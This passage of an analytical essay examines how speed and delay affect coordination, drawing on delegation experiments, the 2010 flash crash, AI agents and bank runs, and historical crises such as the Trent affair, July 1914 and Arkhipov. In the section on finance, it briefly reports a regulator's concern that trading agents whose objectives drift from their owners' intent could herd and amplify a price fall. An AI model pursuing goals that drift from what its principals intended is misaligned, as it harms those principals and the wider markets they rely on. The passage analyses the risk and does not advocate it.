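Speed might also help agents coordinate by making it visible that they chose to wait. *Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) studies coordination games in which players may wait before choosing. A player who could take the safe option immediately but waits signals that she intends to choose the option that is best for everyone. Among a bank's depositors, an agent that could have withdrawn in a millisecond but has held off for a minute gives a clearer signal than a person who hasn't withdrawn after an hour, because the person may not have heard the news.

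### Deciding in advance

The delegation experiments have little to do with speed. They test whether people choose differently when they give a machine its instructions beforehand.

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published five such experiments in 2019, with 1,225 participants in all. According to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch had expected machines to make people more selfish, because some earlier research on human intermediaries suggested they would. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four. Each decided whether to run the air conditioning in a stopped car, which was pleasant for the occupant but wasted energy. Half made the choice on the spot and half programmed the car beforehand. Over ten rounds,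 the programmers were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off. De Melo and his co-authors think immediate comfort matters less to people who are planning ahead. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect persisted when participants could change the program at any time, and that it also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars.

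Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game in which players try to avert a shared loss. Six people each received 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

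| Who made the contributions | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people picked from five types | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that people configured themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents together | 16 | 68.8% |

The agents were simple rules, such as always paying 2, or paying only if the others had paid little in the previous round. Participants could not change them once the game began. Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to this commitment, which keeps people from abandoning a good plan when they feel betrayed. On this account, it helps that an agent follows its rule literally, because that holds people to a decision they made calmly.

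The sample is too small to settle whether delegation helped groups succeed. Across the two delegation conditions, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups that did not delegate. If delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 16% of the time. Commitment can't fully explain de Melo's results, since the effect persisted when people were free to change their minds.

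The machine itself may not matter much either. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite another study by de Melo, in which people became just as fair when they simply stated beforehand what they would do in each situation. A written plan could then bring the same benefit as an agent. An AI agent that receives only a broad goal and works out each move as it goes might not bring that benefit, because its principal never has to think the policy through.

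A larger experiment by an overlapping team gave a more mixed result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything if it missed. Some groups could pay only 0, 2 or 4 in a round, and others could also pay 1 or 3. With three options, delegating groups paid in more than groups that played for themselves, but they did not succeed significantly more often. With five options, delegating groups paid in no more and reached the target about half the time, compared with 91% of the groups that played for themselves. Across both versions, 42 of 71 delegating groups succeeded in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played for themselves.

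The delegating groups' contributions were close to the target on average, but some groups overshot it and others fell short. People who played for themselves could watch the pot and adjust what they paid. The agents could respond to the others' payments and switch strategy once, but nobody could correct a badly chosen rule halfway through. An evolutionary model by members of the same team had produced results more favorable to delegation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) reports that, in the model, committing to the wrong delegate did less harm than making mistakes directly. In the experiment, being able to adjust helped more than commitment whenever players had five options.

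Delegation helped people recover from failure. Terrucha and colleagues gave every group an unannounced second game. In groups that delegated, members raised their contributions much more after a failure than after a success. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed contributed less than those that had succeeded, though only seven had failed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal, or may decide less emotionally.

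Other work suggests that people can also become more selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people dealing with each other directly. They also cite a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to behave more selfishly when computer players are present. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), 150 pairs of people drove robotic cars by remote control. Automatic braking made drivers give way more often, but the habit of returning favours could collapse when people left the coordination to the machines.

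### When a reply comes too late

Quick replies sustained cooperation in laboratory experiments where each player could see a defection, punish the defector, and then resume cooperating with the same partner. Few of these conditions hold in a bank run, a market crash or a nuclear first strike.

The bank run is the most favourable of the three. Of the two depositors described earlier, one who waits while the other withdraws gets 40, but if both withdraw together each gets 70. Suppose her AI agent watches for the other's withdrawal and has a probability *q* of getting her request in before it is too late to share equally. If the other depositor stays with probability *p*, waiting is now worth 110*p* + (40 + 30*q*)(1 − *p*). The value of withdrawing immediately stays at 70 + 30*p*, so waiting is better if

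*p* > 3(1 − *q*)/[1 + 3(1 − *q*)]

A 90% chance of reacting in time lowers the threshold from 75% to 23%. A fast agent gives her a kind of insurance, so she can reasonably ignore a rumour.

The same reflex is dangerous if the other depositor withdrew by mistake. A student who defected by accident lost a fraction of a second's earnings, and the pair carried on. At the bank, the second depositor withdraws before anyone can explain the first withdrawal, the bank sells its loans at a loss, and the parties cannot undo the sale. Fast replies therefore discourage deliberate runs but make accidental ones more likely.

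The insurance is also hard to provide on a large scale. If the bank pays in order of arrival and every depositor has an equally fast agent, the first to withdraw may have the money before the others' requests arrive. With thousands of depositors, most cannot be near the front of the queue. Their withdrawals don't punish whoever started the run, because that person already has his money.

In a market crash, fast replies can reward the person who sells first. Sellers are mostly anonymous, so nobody can retaliate against a particular one. When others follow, they push the price down after the first seller has sold. He can then buy the shares back for less, while those who sold at the bottom have taken a loss.

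After a nuclear first strike, the two sides cannot return to cooperation, and if the strike destroys the victim's weapons, the victim cannot retaliate either. Submarines that can survive the strike deter an attacker even if they would take hours to respond, so speed adds little. Speed matters most for missiles that the attack would destroy unless they were launched within minutes. A fast automatic launch would discourage a deliberate attack on them, but a false alarm would also trigger it, as in Bereanu's model.

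Deciding in advance doesn't depend on retaliation, so it might carry over better to bank runs. A depositor who writes her instructions on a quiet day is at least not panicking. But if she doubts the other depositor enough, and her agent couldn't react in time, she would still tell it to withdraw at the first rumour. Players in the shared-loss game had better reasons to be generous. They kept an average of 4 units each if nobody paid in, compared with 20 if everyone paid a fair share, and no player could escape the loss by taking the money out early.

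## Slowness in trading and bank deposits

The laboratory games involved small groups and small sums. Financial markets provide evidence on a larger scale, with thousands of participants and a timed record of every trade. Trading firms were handing decisions to computers long before language models existed. Most bank depositors, by contrast, still decide for themselves when to move their money.

### The flash crash, minute by minute

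On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades entirely by computer. The federal regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account of the day. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' timeline at length, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds some figures.

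| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Dealers and long-term investors buy at first. Arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell shares, which carries the fall into the stock market. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level early that day. The exchange halts E-mini trading. |
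| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 individual shares and funds go through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back where it was before the fall. |

The selling program's instructions were to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It followed them as prices fell and for more than five minutes after prices began to recover. Someone entering the orders by hand would probably have stopped to find out why the buyers had left.

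The same fund company had sold on this scale before, according to the official inquiry. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the order took about 20 minutes. Computers were involved both times, so the difference in speed came largely from the instructions. A price limit would have added some of the delay that a person's hesitation might have caused.

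The 9% rule also contained a feedback loop. Traders who bought from the program often resold to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and therefore the program's target. Suppose each contract changed hands five times within a minute, counting the first sale. One extra contract sold would then add five to the volume, so the program would sell 0.45 more in the next minute, 0.2 more in the minute after that, and so on, for a total of about 1.8. If each contract changed hands twelve times, every round of extra sales would be larger than the last. (These resale figures are invented, but the 9% is real.)

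### Fast traders and the missing buyers

In a futures market, dealers buy contracts from people who want to sell now and sell them to people who want to buy a little later. They can absorb a temporary surplus of sellers, but only up to the number of contracts they are willing to hold.

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by behaviour and identified about 200 that bought and sold throughout the day while holding very little. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The average high-frequency trader traded about 30 times as often as the average market maker.

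The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell. Before the halt, the program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute. If nobody else had been buying, that pace would have filled the dealers' capacity in a little over two minutes. Spread over five hours, the same order would have come to 250 contracts a minute. Filling the dealers' capacity would then have taken 24 minutes, which would have given long-term investors more time to notice a bargain.

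Some of them did notice. FOW reports that long-term investors bought about 50,000 contracts during the fall, ten times as many as in the same period on the previous three days. But long-term sellers sold about 80,000, thirteen times as many as usual. The program accounted for less than half of those sales, so it did not cause the imbalance alone.

In a June 2010 survey cited in slides on the research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to volatility on the day of the crash. According to the slides, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. They tended to buy in the same second that the price rose and sell in the same second that it fell. This relationship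 between trades and prices did not change during the crash, though it did for the market makers.

This shows that the fast traders did not start the fall, but they may have added to it. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped significantly further. The market makers, who traded more slowly, kept their contracts until after the halt, but they never held more than 1,500, too few to have made much difference. Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts by their trading patterns, not by whether a person or a computer made the decisions, so the market makers may have waited because of their strategy rather than human slowness.

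If the fast traders were behaving normally, the flash crash did not require a malfunction. The selling program followed its owner's instructions, the dealers kept within their usual limits, and the arbitrageurs closed gaps between prices as they do every day. Together they produced a collapse that benefited almost none of them, which is the closest real example of what we would expect if the friction argument is right.

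Researchers have disputed the program's part in the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the market data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, which would have pushed the price down less than selling to buyers already waiting. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found instead that half of its orders were market orders, which take the best price available at once. They also think the usual link between the prices of E-minis and shares may have broken down, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere.

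### Five seconds of delay

The exchange's halt was automatic. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. When the exchange's computers detected that a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points, they stopped matching buyers with sellers. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed.

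CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause let traders supply "much needed liquidity" and so led the whole market to recover. The company was praising its own mechanism, and one event cannot show what would have happened without it. Buyers might have returned anyway because the price had already fallen so far. Still, the timing is striking, particularly because the market recovered while the original selling program kept running after the halt.

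Once everyone had to stop selling for five seconds, buyers caught up very quickly. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to read a screen and think, so computers probably placed most of the orders that came back. That would mean the correction also happened at machine speed, which counts against the premise that corrections cannot keep up with actions.

There was no shared halt on trading in individual shares that afternoon. The official inquiry found that many trading firms' own systems stopped instead when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the danger. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but their caution removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop orders from ordinary investors. The most extreme prices of the day followed. Hesitation by sellers can steady prices in a panic, but here it made the fall worse because it held back mainly buyers.

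Speed may also discourage the dealers on whom a market depends. On the three ordinary days before the crash, the price tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought, and it stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this consistent with theories in which the fastest traders accept slower dealers' offers before the dealers can update them. A dealer who expects to lose money this way has a reason to offer less.

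### When people handled the orders

Human traders did not prevent the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, fell 22.6%. People on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange handled much of the trading. The exchange relied on specialists, dealers with a duty to keep trading orderly, but they received more sell orders than they could absorb.

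Computers also played a part in the 1987 crash. Some large funds followed formulas for selling index futures as prices fell, and those sales pushed prices down further. But slowness made matters worse too. Orders piled up, reported prices went out of date, and investors could not be sure whether their trades had gone through. An overloaded trading floor slows both action and correction. An investor who can't find out the current price has a reason to sell without waiting to learn it, and a potential buyer has a reason to stay away.

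The two crashes suggest that when sellers outnumber buyers by more than dealers can handle, a market can fail whether people or machines are in charge. In 2010, automated trading shortened the fall to minutes and also shortened the recovery.

A cleaner test would remove the people from a market and change nothing else. The New York Stock Exchange came close to this in March 2020, when it closed its trading floor because of the covid pandemic and moved to fully electronic trading. But computers already did most of the trading, and the remaining floor brokers were useful mainly for their judgement, for example about how to handle a large order near the close. If the market became less stable without them, the cause could therefore be the loss of their judgement rather than their slowness. The closure also coincided with one of the most turbulent months in the market's history.

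### Customers who leave their money in place

A bank can lend out its deposits because most customers usually leave their money where it is. Some stay out of loyalty, but many others never compare interest rates, dislike the paperwork of moving, or do not follow financial news. *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits*, published by Curinos, a company that advises banks, credits this inertia with protecting bank funding for decades.

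Inertia is the extreme case of slowness, in which the customer makes no decision at all. It protects a bank directly, because inattentive customers do not withdraw, and it also changes what attentive customers should do. In the earlier example of two depositors, each should wait if the chance that the other waits is above three quarters. Suppose the other depositor has an 80% chance of never hearing a rumour about the bank. Even if she would certainly withdraw on hearing it, there is an 80% chance that she waits. A depositor who hears the rumour should therefore wait too. If the other depositor is in the same position, she should also wait, so a run does not start when both reason this way.

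If both depositors instead have AI agents that read the news all night, the chance of missing the rumour drops almost to zero. A run becomes possible again, even though the bank is as sound as before and neither agent has made a mistake.

Fintech Takes describes the same problem on a larger scale. Many customers of a troubled bank tell their agents to minimise the risk of loss. When the bank publishes bad news, each agent separately concludes that the bank has become riskier and does what its customer asked by moving the money elsewhere. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* contrasts a human depositor, who might pause, telephone the bank or wait for confirmation, with an agent or a company's automated treasury system, which might act on a risk alert immediately.

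However, customers who never move their savings often earn less interest than they could. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* names deposits and credit cards as the two sources of revenue that AI agents threaten most, because both rely heavily on customers who do not shop around. An agent that moves a customer's savings to a better account helps the customer, and a bank that loses deposits this way may simply have been paying too little interest.

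Agents could also make runs less likely by acting earlier. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) describes tools that would instantly move deposits according to the customer's criteria, such as interest, the bank's perceived safety, or diversification. In the United States, federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. If an agent spread a company's cash across enough banks to stay under that limit at each, the company would have little reason to join a run on any of them. The IMF publication still warns that bank runs could become significantly more frequent, but stresses that the future effect of AI is uncertain. It adds that identity checks may not stop an AI tool from opening accounts for a customer who has uploaded the necessary documents, so agents might avoid the delays that paperwork now causes.

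### Silicon Valley Bank

The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, the fastest large run on record, shows how little inertia some depositors already have. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and 94% of its deposits were not federally insured at the end of 2022. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its long-term investments. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, or 24.3% of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

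Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, use a simplified balance sheet to explain why depositors hurried to withdraw. The bank had $173.1 billion in deposits but only $13 billion in assets that it could turn into cash at once, enough to repay 7.5% of the deposits. Customers withdrew more than three times that amount in one day. If the bank had then sold its other $174 billion of assets at a 15% discount, it would have raised $160.9 billion in total, or 93 cents for every dollar it owed. Customers who withdrew first would have been repaid in full, leaving the last to bear the shortfall. The 15% discount is an assumption, but any discount of about that size creates the same incentive to withdraw early.

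Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over the ten days before regulators closed it in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank, which was much smaller, lost more than twice as much in a single day in 2023. The obvious explanation is that by then customers could read about the trouble and move their money on the same phone.

But the two banks had very different customers. Washington Mutual mainly served households, many with balances small enough to be fully insured. Silicon Valley Bank served companies with large uninsured balances, and many of them took advice from the same investors. Such customers might have left quickly even with the technology of 2008, since large depositors have been able to move money by wire for decades. In 1984, foreign institutions used electronic transfers in a run on Continental Illinois, then one of the biggest American banks. The contrast between 2008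 and 2023 therefore probably overstates the effect of phones and apps.

Evidence from other banks in March 2023 supports the same conclusion. Rajan and Ruaño cite work by Cipriani and colleagues, who used detailed payments data to identify 22 banks that suffered run-like outflows. A small number of large depositors drove these runs, and the banks tended to have weak balance sheets. Rajan and Ruaño also cite Cookson and colleagues, who found that social media fuelled the run on Silicon Valley Bank and that exposure to social media was associated with wider distress among regional banks. The two findings are compatible because a rumour can spread widely on social media and still do most of its damage through the few large depositors it reaches.

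People caused the bank run of March 2023 using telephones, messages and ordinary online banking. AI agents would shorten the reaction time of the largest depositors, who already react within hours. They could make a bigger difference for households, most of which currently do not react at all.

More time does not always help. In March 2023 a group of large banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, another bank under pressure, to restore confidence in it. It still failed in early May. The extra weeks gave its managers and regulators a chance to find a buyer or more funding, but could not raise the value of its old loans.

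Where a rescue is possible, its speed depends mainly on officials. The American authorities announced that they would protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors on the Sunday after the bank closed, three days after the mass withdrawal. A run that took minutes would be over long before such a decision. Some of the delay is avoidable. An interviewee in Banking Dive proposes that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should be able to see in real time which assets each bank could pledge for an emergency loan. It could then respond faster, even to a run that began at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, without slowing withdrawals.

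### How far finance has delegated

In 2026 central bankers began to treat such a run as a practical concern. In *Agents of change*, delivered at a European Central Bank forum in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said that consumers and merchants mainly use agents for recommendations and carry out the transactions themselves. She expected both patterns to change, perhaps quickly.

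Breeden's main worry about trading was that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify a fall in prices, especially if their objectives had also drifted from what their owners intended. Such similarity can cause trouble at any speed. She doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do.

In November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr's *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026) warned more directly about deposits. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his concern that even legitimate agents, acting at great speed for ordinary customers, could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) explains that he had in mind agents that detect a better interest rate or a sign of strain and move deposits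 automatically. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's (信報財經新聞) *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) adds that such a run could unfold within minutes.

Reuters also reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. They were worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies, and the chance that disappointing AI profits would pull down share prices, so the figure is weak evidence about bank runs.

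Like Breeden, Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes. AI in trading could make the financial system either more or less stable, according to an earlier Federal Reserve speech in November 2025.

American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that the brokerage Robinhood has launched trading by AI agents. Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts with no way to prove that the customers had authorised them. A bank that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's has good reason to block the transfer or phone the customer. For now, this restores some human friction at the bank, however fast the agent is.

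Other observers think a run by agents is a distant prospect. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons Muse, Meta's AI agent, or a rival will not empty consumers' bank accounts any time soon. Customers do have to choose an agent, connect it to their account and give it permission to move money, and people who have not changed banks in twenty years may be slow to do any of this.

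But such an agent is appealing because it overcomes inertia. A customer needs to set it up only once, and it keeps watching even when the customer ignores the bank. The forecast therefore depends on how slowly people adopt agents, and is little help in predicting how the agents would behave once adopted.

A run could also happen without households adopting these agents. The runs of March 2023 depended on a small number of large depositors, and companies have more reason than households to automate how they manage their cash. At Silicon Valley Bank, withdrawals by customers holding 7.5% of the deposits could have used up the bank's ready cash. If a few hundred company treasuries gave their agents similar instructions about risk, they could threaten a similar bank while the general public was still moving money by hand.

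### Simulated depositors

Nobody can safely observe AI agents causing a bank run, so some researchers simulate depositors with language models. Rajan and Ruaño used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to play the customers of three banks modeled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. The model received a description of one depositor's situation, including the bank's condition, whether insurance covered the deposit, how many customers had withdrawn in the previous round, and what the depositor's contacts had posted online. It then chose to withdraw the money or leave it in the bank, and could write a post for others to read. Twitter data from March 2023 shaped the network of contacts.

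In the full simulation, 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones. First Republic lost 40% of its deposits and failed, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. Rajan and Ruaño ran 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points. Denser connections among a bank's customers made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. The risk of one bank's failure spreading to another jumped when the setting for how strongly news spread between banks reached about 0.10.

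Some of these results follow from choices that Rajan and Ruaño made in advance. The perceived risk of default at Silicon Valley Bank rises on a fixed schedule, and First Republic receives its rescue money in a fixed round. The simulation closes Silicon Valley Bank once customers have withdrawn 25% of deposits, but allows First Republic to lose 35% and the regional bank 40%. The banks fail in the same order as in real life partly because Rajan and Ruaño started them in that order. The effect of denser connections is more informative because it comes from varying one feature while holding the finances constant.

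Rajan and Ruaño's comparison with economic theory contains mistakes. They place Silicon Valley Bank in a middle range where the outcome depends on what depositors expect of each other, but the score they give it, 0.930, is just above the range's upper limit of 0.926. In another calculation, depositors are supposed to withdraw if they receive a signal below 0.251. Since the bank's score is far above that, almost nobody should run, yet they conclude that more than 99% would. Their claim that the simulation predicts the real run better than the theory does is therefore unreliable.

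To check how well the simulated customers stand in for people, Rajan and Ruaño gave the language model the choices from a laboratory experiment. People in the experiment picked between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. The model's choices moved in the same direction as people's when the fragile bank became more vulnerable, but they were more uniform, with fewer of the odd or slightly foolish decisions that people make.

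That uniformity is a defect in a model of human depositors, but it might be an accurate forecast if customers handed their accounts to agents built on one language model. Customers who leave their deposits in place for no good reason help to keep a bank open. One experiment with one small model cannot establish how uniform real agents would be, and customers would give them different instructions. The simulation also does not test speed, because time in it passes in rounds. A test of the friction argument would run the same depositors at different speeds against a central bank that always needed a fixed time, such as two days, to arrange a rescue.

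*Bank Run, Interrupted*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, comes closer to testing a correction. It uses a language model to simulate customers from a cross-section of the population, shows them a viral post designed to cause panic, and varies the message the bank sends in reply. The resulting chances of withdrawal go into a model of how a run spreads from person to person. A bank can message all its customers within seconds, so if the right words calm them, at least one kind of correction could keep pace with an online rumour. The message might have less effect on an automated agent if its instructions mention only the bank's finances, or more if the bank can send figures the agent can verify.

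The Bank of England, the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are also experimenting with trading agents. Their Project Logos places agents built on language models in a simulated financial market. Breeden said the aim was to find out which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding. She also raised the possibility of building public goals, such as stability, into the agents' objectives. An agent that held back from selling to protect the market would no longer act entirely in its owner's interest, and the owner might prefer a competitor's agent that sells.

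## Hesitation in international crises

Depositors and traders can act within seconds of deciding. For most of history, governments could not deal with each other that quickly because their messages travelled by ship, which delayed both threats and peace offers.

### Slow messages before the Atlantic cable

On 8 November 1861, in the first year of the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the US Navy stopped the *Trent*, a British mail steamer, and took off two Confederate envoys on their way to Europe. Public opinion in the northern states strongly supported him. The British government protested, and the two countries came close to war. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic had failed within weeks of opening in 1858, so a message took about ten days or more to cross.

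The news reached London on 27 November. Prince Albert toned down the cabinet's demand for the envoys' release. The demand left by ship on 1 December and reached Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, on the 18th. Lyons showed it privately to Secretary of State William Seward and waited until the 23rd to present it formally, which gave the Americans a few more days. On the 26th, Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the envoys. London learned of the decision on 8 January, six weeks after the crisis began there.

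*Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003) uses the affair as one of three case studies of how the telegraph changed diplomacy. Nickles argues that faster disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed quickly. If a cable had been working in 1861, an angry cabinet could have sent its first draft the same night and received an angry reply by morning.

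The two governments also had reasons for restraint that were unrelated to delay. *Lessons in Diplomacy* (Journal of the Civil War Era, 2017) describes the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, as already extremely cautious. The Crimean War had gone badly, he depended on a diverse alliance in Parliament, and there was a growing desire to avoid the expense of war. Lincoln was already fighting one war. These reasons to settle would have applied even if messages had taken minutes. Britain also used the weeks of waiting to ship troops to Canada, so the delay gave people time to prepare for a fight as well as to calm down.

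Half a century earlier, slow messages may have helped to start a war. The United States objected to British orders that restricted neutral countries' trade with Napoleon's Europe. On 16 June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the orders. The US Senate voted for war the next day, by 19 to 13, and President Madison signed the declaration on the 18th, while news of the announcement was still crossing the Atlantic. With a transatlantic telegraph cable, senators could have read the announcement before they voted, and a few changed votes would have defeated the declaration.

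However, Madison did not stop the war when the news arrived. Britain still claimed the right to take sailors off American ships, and the two sides did not sign a peace treaty until December 1814. Because messages travelled slowly, they lost a chance to avoid the war, but the delay was probably not its only cause.

The two cases fit the race between action and correction. In 1812 Congress could declare war without waiting for word from London, but the correction had to cross an ocean. In 1861 the British demand had to cross the ocean too, so the slow crossing also delayed the next hostile step.

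Lyons's decision to wait before presenting the demand also shows that the person delivering a message can add his own delay. The Publishers Weekly review of Nickles's book *Under the Wire* reports his conclusion that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats abroad of their autonomy.

### July 1914

By 1914 governments could exchange telegrams within hours, and they did so constantly in the weeks before the First World War. Their armies depended on railway timetables, and each general staff feared that it could not catch up with a rival who began to mobilise a day or two earlier. This put the governments in much the same position as the two depositors in the assurance game.

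The deadlines in July 1914 were short. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum of 23 July, and on 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising. Between the two ultimatums, Tsar Nicholas II hesitated. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from his cousin, the German emperor Wilhelm II. His ministers and generals argued that a partial mobilisation would wreck the plans for a full one, and they persuaded him to restore the order the next afternoon. His hesitation delayed general mobilisation by less than a day, and the governments reached no agreement in that time.

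On 1 August Wilhelm hesitated as well. A misleading report from London suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and he wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The plan did not allow the emperor to change course at that stage.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the timetables, which would make 1914 a strong example of people acting faster than they could correct mistakes. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders were willing to have a war, and even wanted one. If he was right, another week would not have helped much, because they would not have used it to reverse a decision they did not regard as a mistake. Slowness may even have done harm at the start. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to respond to the murder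 of its archduke, and by then much of the sympathy abroad had faded.

### The submarine officer

Nuclear weapons cut the time for decisions to minutes and left the first decision to junior people. Two Soviet officers have become the standard examples of hesitation that prevented a catastrophe.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were tracking the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropping small charges to signal that it should surface. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that a US Navy cable had forwarded the procedures for surfacing and identifying submarines three days earlier. The signals may have sounded like an attack to the crew. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, and its officers were out of contact with Moscow and could not tell whether a war had started.

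According to Peace News, three Soviet officers agree that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare that torpedo while the submarine was still under water, then changed his mind and surfaced. He needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire it. One of them was Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be on board. Another officer, Vadim Orlov, credited Arkhipov with persuading Savitsky. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that Arkhipov had "saved the world".

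Arkhipov himself described a different moment of danger. He spoke about it in public only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997, according to the National Security Archive. An English translation is titled *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. In passages quoted by the Archive, he said that after the submarine surfaced, an American aircraft turned on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. He said the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. Arkhipov played down both his own part and how close Savitsky came to firing.

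The accounts differ on who stopped whom, but in each of them a short pause was enough because the officers could see from the surface that nobody was trying to sink them. An emergency dive would have cut them off from that evidence, so it would have been dangerous even if nobody had touched the torpedo.

Blanton's phrase assumes a lot about what would have happened next, and the step from one torpedo to a general war was not automatic. Savitsky would have needed the other officers to agree, and President Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to a nuclear explosion at sea. Kennedy might have held back, though nobody would want to rely on that.

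The rule requiring three officers to consent protected B-59 because the officers could disagree. An AI system could easily follow a similar rule, but if the three approvals came from copies of one model, the copies might all misread the searchlights in the same way, and the rule would provide much less protection.

### The officer at the warning centre

In September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that ran the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when its computer reported incoming American missiles. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to be massive and the monitors showed only five missiles, and because ground-based radars showed no sign of an attack. He reported a false alarm. Investigators eventually found that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile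 launches.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, disputes the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war in a 2022 post on his research project's website, Russian Nuclear Forces. He accepts Petrov's account of that night and thinks Petrov deserves praise. His objection is about what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm.

The computer sent its alarms up the chain of command automatically. At least three more layers of assessment sat above Petrov's centre: the command of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. Even if none had, the General Staff and the political leaders could have done no more than issue a preliminary command, which would have prepared the missile forces to retaliate without launching anything.

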